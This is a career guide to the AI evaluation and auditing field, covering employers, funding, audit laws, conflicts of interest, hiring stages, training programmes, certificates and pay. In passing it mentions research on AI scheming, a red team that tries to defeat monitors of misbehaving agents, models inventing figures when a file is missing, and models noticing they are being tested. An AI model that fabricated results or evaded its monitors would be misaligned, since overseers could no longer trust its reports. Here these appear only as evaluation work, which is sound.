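METR is a charity in Berkeley, California. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for joint work on evaluations (RAND, 2024). METR received $13.6 million in contributions that year. In November 2025, it was still looking for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. In the six months to 14 August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the figure is not quite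 comparable with the 2024 total.

METR now has more trouble finding researchers than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had been struggling to hire enough researchers. Most of its jobs are technical, and its website lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides leadership and policy staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its spring recruits included researchers from leading doctoral programmes, infrastructure contractors who became permanent staff, an experienced chief operating officer and a nonprofit founder. METR suits strong engineers and researchers who want to publish their findings.

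Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, planned to grow from 20 to more than 40 employees within a year when it advertised for a *People Operations Manager* in about September 2026. In *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, an appeal from about late 2025, it set a fundraising target of $11 million for the year and said it earned about 20% of its funding. It planned to spend 60% of the new money on research, including more engineers and ten times as much computing power.

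Transluce suits people who like working with people outside their organisation. One of its engineering posts involves answering urgent questions about model behaviour for policymakers, civil society groups and AI companies. A governance post is for someone with both a technical and a policy background. That person would help set standards through the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce organises.

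SecureBio is also a nonprofit, and the most natural employer in this group for biologists.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) researches audit standards and promotes policies that would encourage audits, but does not conduct audits itself. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, calls it a think tank. It would suit a researcher who wants to help write the rules for audits rather than carry them out. At its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of operations, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

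### Specialist companies

Apollo Research was a nonprofit project until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round. Apollo reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. One of these seats is for when the board expands. Philanthropy still pays for some of Apollo's governance work and research.

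Apollo Research's jobs changed along with its legal form. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo said that evaluations had become its second priority, after research into how scheming arises. It also sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents. An undated Apollo hiring notice listed nine posts, four of them on the Watcher team. Apollo therefore suits researchers who want to study scheming and engineers who want to build a product, but it may disappoint someone who hopes to run evaluations full time. It offers equity and has offices in London and San Francisco. In May 2026 it was preparing to open a Washington office for policy work.

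Apollo's commercial plans could complicate its role as an outside assessor. It said it would sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, so a company it evaluates could also become a customer. The evaluators' September open letter asked embedded evaluators to avoid this kind of tie.

Vals AI builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The company suits engineers who care more about whether models can do professional work than about catastrophic risk.

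Goodfire is a better fit for interpretability researchers. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities and needs security engineers. ITPro reported that Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An engineer there who sets up a test badly can cause a serious incident and may damage the firm's reputation with several clients at once.

### Consultancies and accounting firms

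Accenture is placing staff from Faculty, its specialist AI business, at Anthropic. They will test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Consultancy suits people who like changing clients and can explain technical findings to managers. It also lets them move to other work when a project ends.

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are hiring many AI specialists, but few of the jobs seem to involve auditing AI. The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of more than 50,000 job adverts in six English-speaking countries. AI skills were a core requirement in almost 7% of the firms' adverts in 2025, up from less than 2% in 2022. Audit posts made up just under 3%. About four-fifths of the AI posts required coding.

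Most adverts that asked for both AI and auditing experience were for people to build AI tools for financial audits, so it helps applicants who want to audit AI systems to check whether the job is to inspect a client's model or to help accountants use one. The percentages are shares of adverts, which may differ from shares of positions because one advert can fill several.

Brundage expects accounting and testing firms to move into AI safety audits. He imagines teams that combine auditors, penetration testers, AI safety researchers and academics. If he is right, an accountant with some technical knowledge could enter the field without becoming a machine-learning engineer. The 2025 adverts give this forecast little support.

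### AI developers' own teams

AI developers need people to build evaluations, attack safeguards, monitor internal agents and write risk reports. At Anthropic, for example, these are separate specialities. The Alignment Stress-Testing team critiques the company's risk reports, and other teams assess risk. These jobs suit people who want to test a model early and see their colleagues fix the problems they find.

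AI developers pay their in-house evaluators with money from investors and customers, so the evaluators don't have to raise funds. As outside evaluation grows, developers also need staff to arrange access, gather documents and answer questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Three Google DeepMind employees wrote an accompanying post about the pilot.

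### Public bodies

Governments hire for technical posts as well as policy ones. The UK's AI Security Institute offers the widest choice of posts and has advertised for engineers, virologists and social scientists. It also funds work at other organisations, and METR lists it among its supporters. The institute suits people who want to do technical work in the public service and can accept that it has no power to block the release of a model.

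Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI suits someone who wants to both test AI systems and write standards.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and needs lawyers and policy specialists as well as engineers. It buys much of its technical help from outside. METR has a technical assistance contract with the office, and Transluce has worked for it as a contractor.

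Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards it oversees. In response, it recorded grants of $500,000 to the nonprofit FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for evaluations of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI's evaluations are for a consortium that works for the AI Office. Someone who wants to help enforce European law may therefore find donor-funded technical work at a nonprofit in another country.

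### Laws that create audit work

Legislators have begun to turn voluntary audits into legal duties, but very few of these duties applied in 2026.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main effect on audit work |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Sets standards for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors |
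| Illinois SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | Requires assessments of high-risk systems, and its code of practice gives outside evaluators access to the riskiest general-purpose models |
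| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Would bring independent verification organisations into federal law |

An independent verification organisation is a legally recognised private body that checks AI systems against safety criteria. California has set out who these bodies are and how the public can find an auditor. It has not settled whether developers must let evaluators work inside their companies. Jefferson Public Radio reported that this question went to the expert group advising the governor on audit standards.

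Illinois has created the clearest demand, because its law specifies which companies must buy an audit and by when. The market will be narrow, since few frontier developers earn more than the law's threshold of $500 million a year. These are compliance audits, so they should create more work for people who check procedures and records than for people who build tests.

The Illinois law will require external audits from 2028, which weakens one criticism of the field. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations only make sense alongside regulations that do not exist, and that Apollo's published plan wrongly assumed the law would require external audits. The criticism still applies where the Illinois law does not say what must happen after a bad result.

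Under the European code of practice, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" should give outside evaluators free access, but the code doesn't provide for anyone to pay the evaluators. Kahn notes that the AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of developers' own evaluation procedures, although some people think it implies them.

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in autumn 2026, has sponsors from both parties, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and OpenAI has supported its provision on independent verification. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar verification bodies, and nearly 30 countries have supported a statement calling for independent evaluations, but none of these developments guarantees jobs.

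Brundage also predicts demand from insurers, investors and large companies that buy AI models. An insurer might refuse to cover a business that relies on an unaudited model. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, they could be sued after an accident for failing to commission audits. Brundage says his institute talks to insurers often, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has given it money, though neither shows that insurers are ordering audits yet.

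Legal requirements could also make the work less satisfying. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues instead that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Both could be right, depending on how precisely the law defines an adequate audit.

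### Audits of hiring tools and other business systems

Businesses use AI to sort job applications, approve loans and decide who receives a service. Auditing these systems is a separate job market with different clients and skills. Auditors usually focus on whether the system treats groups of people fairly, whether it is accurate, and whether the business has followed the law.

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The central measure is the impact ratio:

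impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

The auditor can do this calculation in a spreadsheet. She spends more of her time finding out where the data came from, whether it is complete, and what the employer means by "selected". The work suits people with a background in statistics, employment law, human resources or internal audit, and rarely requires knowing how to train a frontier model. Demand depends partly on employers, who initially decide whether the law covers their software.

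In the EU, the AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applications, can go on the market. Providers can assess many of these systems themselves, although Kahn describes the assessment as external. The Act will therefore create in-house compliance jobs as well as work for outside auditors. These jobs may arrive later than candidates expect, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

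Business audit experience can help with the company-review side of frontier auditing, because both involve checking claims against records. It is much less useful for building a cyber range or searching for a hidden objective in a model.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. It said it does so because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. A developer can get an evaluation faster by paying for it directly. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors who publish an unfavourable report have to wonder whether they will keep getting work.

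Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't need fees from AI developers, but they can still depend on them in other ways. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It still relies on developers for access to unreleased models, and it uses many free tokens that they provide. Bauer-Kahan said she had heard evaluators say that they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in, a worry that evaluators who charge nothing could share.

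Employers can become dependent on donors too. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Coefficient Giving also supports AVERI and was one of the main supporters of FAR.AI when it raised more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If its priorities changed, several employers might have to cut jobs at the same time. METR has a wider range of donors, including foundations, individuals and a public body.

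Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to contribute to a pooled fund that would hire evaluators. An evaluator's next fee would then no longer depend directly on what it reported, provided that the fund also chose the evaluator. If each developer could still choose its own, evaluators would have the same reason to please it. Anthropic supports the idea, but when it engaged Accenture in September 2026, it said that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

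Governments fund evaluation either by employing evaluators directly, as Britain does, or by buying work from outside, as the EU's AI Office does. Both arrangements protect evaluators from a developer's displeasure but expose their work to politics and budget cuts. METR's European contract provides a small part of its income, so losing it would not threaten the organisation.

### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

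Critics of developer-paid audits often point to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans into investments and paid credit-rating agencies to rate their safety. If an analyst thought an investment did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more obliging agency. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects AI developers to treat private verifiers the same way.

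Scholl, an independent policy analyst, directs his argument at a proposal by the nonprofit Fathom. Under this proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license verifiers to check whether companies achieve them. Developers could choose to take part, and those certified by a verifier would receive some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence.

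Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, agrees that private verifiers could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". He thinks this is why the government has to oversee them through licensing. He also argues that expert verifiers would keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Supporters hope competition will lead verifiers to invent better tests.

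Scholl answers that the government had approved the rating agencies too. Their penalties came years later and never threatened their survival, whereas an agency that refused to go along would have lost business immediately. He adds that some customers may prefer a lenient verifier because they won't bear the full cost of an AI accident. He also points out that solid evidence of vaccine safety has not kept the facts about vaccines out of politics.

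A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a verifier has five clients that each pay $4 million a year. If it fails one client's model, it may lose $4 million a year. If it passes the model wrongly, it may lose its licence and all $20 million. Looking only at money, leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is above

4 / 20 = 20%

With 20 clients the threshold falls to 5%, so a large verifier has more reason to be strict. But Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few of them. A verifier big enough to have a lot to lose might therefore also be too big for the government to close.

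The threat of losing a licence works only if someone can catch a lax verifier before a disaster happens. A regulator could repeat a sample of audits, and Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge them. The government could also assign verifiers at random, so that a verifier would no longer lose a client by failing its model. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. Losing that competition seems acceptable, because competition for clients also rewards speed and leniency, and verifiers could still compete on quality for their licences.

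An earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic would let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on the companies they oversee. Scholl criticises Fathom for leaving this power out. Licensed verifiers look defensible if the government controls who audits whom and checks the verifiers' work. Otherwise, the comparison with rating agencies is a good reason to distrust them.

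### How each source of money affects job security

Work that a developer pays for lasts as long as the contract, and the developer decides whether to renew it. A small firm with one or two such clients is therefore a risky employer. A consultant at Accenture can more easily move to another project when a contract ends. In-house evaluators' jobs depend instead on the company's finances and on whether managers continue to value their work.

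Donor-funded jobs are more secure when the organisation already has enough money for several years. AVERI's first $7.5 million would have covered about 14 months of its two-year plan, assuming even spending. METR is in a much stronger position, but it will eventually need new donations if it expands to match its current funding. Transluce wants to grow its earned revenue into a sustainable business, which would make it depend less on donors and more on clients.

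Vals AI's funding round comes to about $1.3 million per employee, which is comfortable for a young company. Investors will still expect it to grow, and a company that hires ahead of sales may have to lay people off if customers don't appear. The same applies to Apollo's product team.

Government posts depend less on any one company or donor, but ministers can change an institute's priorities. Jobs that rely on audit laws should eventually be among the steadiest, because companies will have to keep buying audits even in bad years. For frontier developers in Illinois, that requirement begins only in 2028. Someone who joins a new audit firm before then should ask how it will pay salaries in the meantime, and how much of its income comes from its largest client or donor.

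## How people enter the field

Employers of frontier evaluators usually test candidates on a sample of the work before hiring them. Few people have years of experience in such a young occupation, so employers learn less from a CV than they would in accounting or law. METR, Apollo Research and AISI publish enough about their hiring for candidates to prepare for most of it.

### What each hiring stage measures

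METR's hiring process has up to five stages. It pays candidates for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and reimburses their travel.

| Stage | What it probably measures | How to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Code screen | Whether the candidate writes correct code at a reasonable speed | Do short timed exercises, such as extracting results from a messy log |
| Take-home work test | Judgement on a task with incomplete instructions | Finish a small evaluation in three hours, including the write-up |
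| Technical interview | Whether the candidate understands her own choices | Explain an old project to someone who keeps asking why |
| Behavioural interview | How she handles mistakes, deadlines and disagreement | Recall real events, including one that went badly |
| In-person trial of about two days | What she is like to work with | Practise asking questions early and showing unfinished work |

METR's March 2026 advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, says that the work tests matter most and that the trial can be flexible. Older accounts of METR's hiring process may mislead candidates. In a general notice from 2023, METR (2026) described a trial of one to four weeks, which few people with a job could have managed.

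Apollo Research's hiring process takes candidates about seven hours after the initial application. *We're hiring* lists a 30-minute screening call, a take-home task of 2 to 2.5 hours, typically three one-hour interviews about the role, and an hour with the leadership. In its 2025 adverts, Apollo ruled out LeetCode-style interviews, which use general programming puzzles. One work test, described in *Evals Demonstration Engineer (Contract)*, gave candidates three hours to turn an evaluation that Apollo supplied into a three-minute recorded demonstration. This tests whether they can identify the important result and explain it to someone unfamiliar with it.

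Apollo Research advised applicants for its engineering job to run existing tests from Inspect Evals, a public collection, and compare several models. For its research job, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, it recommended building agent evaluations in Inspect. Apollo lets rejected candidates reapply after six months, or sooner if their experience has changed significantly.

AISI asks technical applicants for a CV and a short written statement, then sets one or two skills assessments and holds two to four interviews. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, lists six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. Candidates might not go through all six.

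AISI is part of the civil service, so written criteria matter more than at METR or Apollo. For an undated Research Scientist post, AISI planned to compare every application with a published list of essential criteria. It used Success Profiles, the civil service's framework for judging candidates, to assess experience and technical skills. An applicant should therefore give evidence for each item on the list. For "developing and testing hypotheses", she might describe an experiment that disproved her hypothesis and what she did next. AISI keeps a reserve list for 12 months, so a good candidate who misses one post may get an offer for another. It gives feedback only to people who reach an interview or assessment.

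Employers differ in how they treat AI use. AISI lets applicants use AI for help, but their examples must be true and come from their own experience, and it may withdraw applications that break this rule. Apollo looks for people who use AI tools and coding agents fluently every day. Anyone starting a take-home task should ask which tools the employer allows.

General coding tests may be a poor guide to later performance. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety mentors, used one for several years. An unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) selection data found that the scores predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. The weak correlation may be partly a statistical artefact, because mentors rated only admitted fellows, most of whom had good scores. In the three cohorts with figures, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation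 in ratings. Rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks ability.

A trusted reference can count for more than any of this. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. Credentials, interviews and publications mattered less. Many organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they try to hire people who need little supervision. MATS describes these findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it benefits from the conclusion because its fellowships produce such references. Still, a newcomer without contacts would be wise to do at least one project with someone whose judgement employers know.

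### A portfolio project

A newcomer can show many of the core skills by completing one small evaluation. For example, she could measure how often a model makes up a figure when it can't open the file containing the real one. This behaviour is narrow enough to score, and it matters to anyone who relies on an agent's work.

She writes 100 short requests, each for one number from a named file, such as the March total in a sales ledger. Each request has two versions. In one, the file is there, and in the other, the tool for reading files returns an error. She needs both because a model that always claimed the file was missing would look perfectly honest if she tested only the version with the error.

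In Inspect, these 200 tasks are the dataset, the solver is a simple agent with the file-reading tool, and the scorer checks the final answer. When the file is missing, any total the model gives counts as invented. Running three models once on every task takes 600 runs. At 3,000 tokens each, that comes to 1.8 million tokens, or $9 at $5 per million.

She then reads every transcript in which the model seems to have invented a figure, and a random sample of the others. If she finds, for example, that her scorer counted "error 404" as a sales figure, she corrects the scorer and reruns it on the saved logs.

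Suppose model A invents a figure in 18 of the 100 missing-file tasks and model B in 10. Both models faced the same tasks, so she should compare them task by task. Say that both invented a figure in 7 tasks, A alone in 11 and B alone in 3. The 7 shared failures don't help to separate the models. If A and B were equally prone to invention, each of the other 14 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would be

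2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2¹⁴ = 5.7%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in 14 tosses, and doubling them allows for a split in either direction. She can report that A invented more figures in this sample, but she can't confidently say that it is worse in general. Three models also give her three pairs to compare, so it's more likely that one difference will look impressive by chance.

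The write-up should include the failed attempts. Perhaps she first called the folder "eval_files", and the models' reasoning mentioned that this was a test. Perhaps an early prompt told them always to give a number, so they were only following instructions. A dated list of versions, with the reason for each change, lets a reader see how she reached the final design. She should also publish the code and logs.

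An employer can learn from a solo project whether a candidate picks a measurable question, checks her own scorer and claims no more than her data supports. The code is weaker evidence of her ability, because a coding agent could have written most of it. The project also doesn't show whether she can navigate a large shared codebase, a skill that MATS's interviewees often found lacking. Fixing a reported bug in Inspect would provide some evidence of that skill, and Inspect's maintainers would review her work in public.

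### Routes by background

Software engineers have the shortest route, since they can already build reliable systems. For its core technology team, AISI selects for production-quality code, speed, Python, communication and teamwork, and treats cybersecurity expertise as an extra. Engineers mainly need to add experience with language-model agents and the habit of asking whether a test measures what it is meant to, and the portfolio project covers both.

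Junior engineers may find it harder to enter the field. MATS's interviewees said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it uncritically. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical execution roles to fall within two to five years. Junior applicants can therefore help their case by explaining what they rejected or rewrote in an agent's code.

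Machine-learning researchers already know how to run experiments and often have publications, which AISI's red team gave as one example of the expertise it wanted. The team was open to both junior and senior candidates. Its research scientists typically choose the questions and are responsible for the conclusions, while its research engineers lead on building the systems. Researchers used to improving benchmark scores have to learn to look for ways a model could score highly without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. For research posts, Apollo also wants direct experience relevant to scheming, deception, control or model organisms. A researcher from another area could get some of this experience by reproducing a published result on an open-weight model and then changing one condition.

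Security specialists know how real attacks happen and how to preserve evidence of them. They have to learn how AI agents work, because an agent's transcript is part of the evidence. METR wants its cyberforensics staff to spend up to several weeks at a time at an AI developer, probably with one to four colleagues, so the work also suits people who are used to visiting clients.

Biologists can tell a protocol that works from one that only sounds plausible, and mainly need to learn how evaluators design and score tests. MATS opened a biosecurity track in its autumn 2026 fellowship, which runs for ten weeks from 28 September. It welcomes technical researchers without machine-learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. The fellowship pays $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. For a portfolio piece, a biologist can plant errors in a harmless procedure,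 such as growing baker's yeast, and test whether models notice them. Publishing questions about dangerous organisms would create a risk and alarm sensible employers.

Accountants, lawyers and compliance auditors already know how to request records, sample them, interview people and defend a conclusion. They need to learn enough of the technical side to know which records should exist, such as training logs and saved checkpoints. One useful exercise is to take a developer's published risk report, rewrite five of its claims as statements that a record could disprove, and list the documents needed to check each one. Doing the exercise with an engineer would show them what the list is missing.

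Employers have advertised few frontier AI jobs for this group so far. Apollo Research recruited its first full-time legal and compliance manager for early 2026, but the job was to build Apollo's own legal functions in Britain, the United States and the EU. A first job at a consultancy, in auditing business AI systems or on a developer's compliance team is more realistic, at least until Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028.

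### What training programmes have achieved

ARENA runs four- to five-week courses in London that teach technical AI safety skills, including a week on evaluations. It received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 course, and 26 people finished. On the last day, six of them had full-time AI safety jobs that would start within four months. ARENA says all six had their offers before the course began, so those jobs can't be counted as results of the course.

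Another six participants were in a hiring process, and two of these processes resulted from being at ARENA or in the shared office that hosts it. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field. The previous course, in January and February 2026, had about 370 applicants and 29 participants. ARENA reported that four were in hiring processes, one as a direct result of the course, and that 24 were applying for jobs or planned to. Neither survey shows how many later found a job.

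The evidence that ARENA teaches useful skills is stronger. Participants in the summer course rated their confidence in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards, though these are self-ratings. Some wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including baselines and statistical significance. Participants estimated that they could have learned the week of evaluation material alone in 1.3 weeks, less than for any other part of the course. Someone who can't attend could therefore make good progress alone, although many participants valued the structure and the people they met.

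MATS reports much better employment figures. In an announcement for its summer 2026 fellowship, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, out of 446 fellows so far. In another announcement, it limited the 80% to alumni who had graduated before 2025, which is a safer claim because recent graduates have had less time to find work.

"Working in AI safety" can also mean several things. MATS reported that 61% of participants in the extension of one of its 2024 programmes were working on AI safety full-time by December of that year. It also reported that 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and 17% had no job yet. These percentages would fit a group of 18 people. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. The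 market has grown since then, so the figures are more useful for interpreting employment claims than for estimating a fellow's chances in 2026.

A later alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, 106 of whom appear in the analysis. The tables suggest that at least 83% of respondents in every cohort worked at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. The survey was voluntary, and people with good jobs were probably more likely to respond. The analysis of MATS alumni treats the results as an upper bound.

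Selection also makes the programmes look more effective than they are. MATS made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, and ARENA made offers to 5–6% of its applicants that season. Twelve of ARENA's 26 participants held or were pursuing doctorates, and eight already had experience in AI safety. Many participants would have done well without the programmes. A fairer test would compare the jobs of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed out, a year later. MATS turns away enough people to make this comparison.

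### Certificates

Three certificates come up often in AI auditing. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit information systems, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). Several training companies certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The prices below are from 2025, and those for the AAIA and AIGP exclude study materials.

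| Certificate | Content | Prerequisites | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit tools and techniques | An existing audit qualification, such as ISACA's CISA | $459 for members, $599 for others |
| AIGP | Principles of AI governance, relevant laws and standards, governing development and use | None | $649 for members, $799 for others |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Planning and leading an audit against the standard | Usually none for the course, but audit experience for full lead-auditor status | Often $1,000 to several thousand dollars, including a course of about five days |

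An experienced auditor would benefit most from the AAIA, which builds on what they already know. The AIGP suits lawyers and compliance staff who need a broad introduction. The ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor course is the most practical for someone who wants to work for a firm that certifies companies. But the standard covers policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing risk, so a company could satisfy it and still release a model that helps people break into networks.

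Evaluation employers don't seem to ask for any of these certificates. Apollo's research advert from 2025, METR's infrastructure advert from March 2026, and AISI's adverts for research scientists and for its red team mention none, though METR's does prefer some knowledge of security compliance requirements. All four are for technical posts, so a consultancy or a corporate audit department may have different requirements. A software engineer or biologist would still do better to spend the money and time on a portfolio project.

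### Accreditation and registration

No certificate in AI auditing yet has the standing that a chartered accountant's qualification has in finance. Governments could create one by certifying individual auditors, or they could accredit audit firms, meaning that an official body checks whether a firm is competent. Brundage and colleagues have proposed one such plan, with tiered certificates. Either approach needs agreement on what a competent audit involves, which the field does not yet have.

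In September 2025, the UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. It planned to bring together interested organisations to start building a profession by writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and by working out what information companies should give their assessors. Professional certification or registration could follow, but the government decided against accrediting firms immediately. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Of these measures, the skills framework will probably matter most to newcomers, because training providers and employers could both adopt it.

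The version of California's AB 1405 that legislators considered in 2025 would require auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, pay a fee and provide specified information before carrying out an audit covered by the bill. Members of the public would be able to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. The fee, the start date and the audits covered may differ in the final text.

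Registering auditors on those terms would make them easier to find and complaints easier to file, but it would not test their competence. Clients would still need to ask what a registered auditor has examined before and who checked that work.

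## Pay in companies, nonprofits and government

In 2026, the nonprofits METR and Transluce advertised salaries for evaluators that were close to those at the leading AI developers and sometimes higher. Government salaries were much lower. Most developers also offer equity (shares or rights to acquire them). For an experienced employee, equity can be worth more than the salary, but it can also lose most of its value.

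### Advertised pay in 2026

The posts in the table below all involve testing frontier models or judging their risks. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* involves building autonomous AI systems, testing them and developing defences against them. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* combines evaluation with training agents to avoid harmful actions. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) involves measuring risks and deciding which matter most.

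Transluce's AI Behavior Engineer assesses how models behave in real use. The AI Security Institute's Control Red Team tries to defeat the monitors developers use to catch misbehaving agents. METR and Apollo Research were hiring people to run and analyse evaluations.

| Employer, post and date | Place | Seniority | Base pay | Allowance or bonus | Equity | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team, 2026 | San Francisco | Depends on job level | $320,000–$850,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
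| OpenAI, Agent Safety, September | San Francisco | No minimum experience given | $380,000–$500,000 | Not stated | Yes, amount not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Risk Assessment, July | US range (also open to London) | At least 5 years | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% bonus target | Discretionary | Not stated |
| METR, Evaluation Execution, August | Berkeley | No minimum experience given | $286,000–$503,000 | Not stated | None, as a nonprofit | Matches up to 8% of salary |
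| Apollo Research, Research Scientist/Engineer, June | London or San Francisco | No industry experience required | £100,000–£200,000 | Not stated | Yes, amount not stated | Matching, rate not stated |
| Transluce, AI Behavior Engineer, June | San Francisco | Mid-level | $310,000–$500,000 | Not stated | None, as a nonprofit | Not stated |
| AI Security Institute, Control Red Team, September | London | Levels 3 to 7 | £39,850–£74,605 | Allowance of £25,150–£70,395 | None | 28.97% of base |

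California requires employers with at least 15 staff to publish the salary range they reasonably expect to pay. The rule does not cover bonuses or shares, and most of these employers say little about either.

A wide pay range can cover several levels of seniority. The range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* advert is again $320,000 to $850,000, covering both senior candidates who will set the research strategy and people who will mainly carry it out. Someone with three years' experience can't tell from the advert whether to expect $350,000 or $500,000.

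Pay also varies between teams at the same company. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), advertised in January, had an estimated base salary of $310,000 to $460,000, plus equity and possible performance bonuses. In August, OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity for work on reducing frontier risks. Google DeepMind pays research scientists more than engineers. Also in August, Effective Altruism's job board listed a risk-modelling scientist post at the company for $207,000 to $300,000, with a 20% bonus target and equity.

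METR pays more for security skills than for evaluation skills. In August it advertised a job as *Platform Engineer, Application Security* at $328,000 to $579,000, about 15% more at both ends than its range for running evaluations. The range for its cloud infrastructure engineers has the same minimum as the range for evaluators, $285,548, but has a lower maximum, $428,581. The infrastructure job requires eight years' experience, so the bottom of its range is not necessarily a junior salary.

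Accounting firms have hired few people specifically to audit AI, so they have no established pay rate for the job. An applicant could compare an offer with what the firm pays its technology auditors and its AI engineers, because the firm might class the job with either group.

### How the UK institute builds a salary

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a technical talent allowance. The allowance is part of their ordinary pay, and they can spend it however they like, according to AISI's page *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. AISI's technical posts fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data staff because of the expertise they require.

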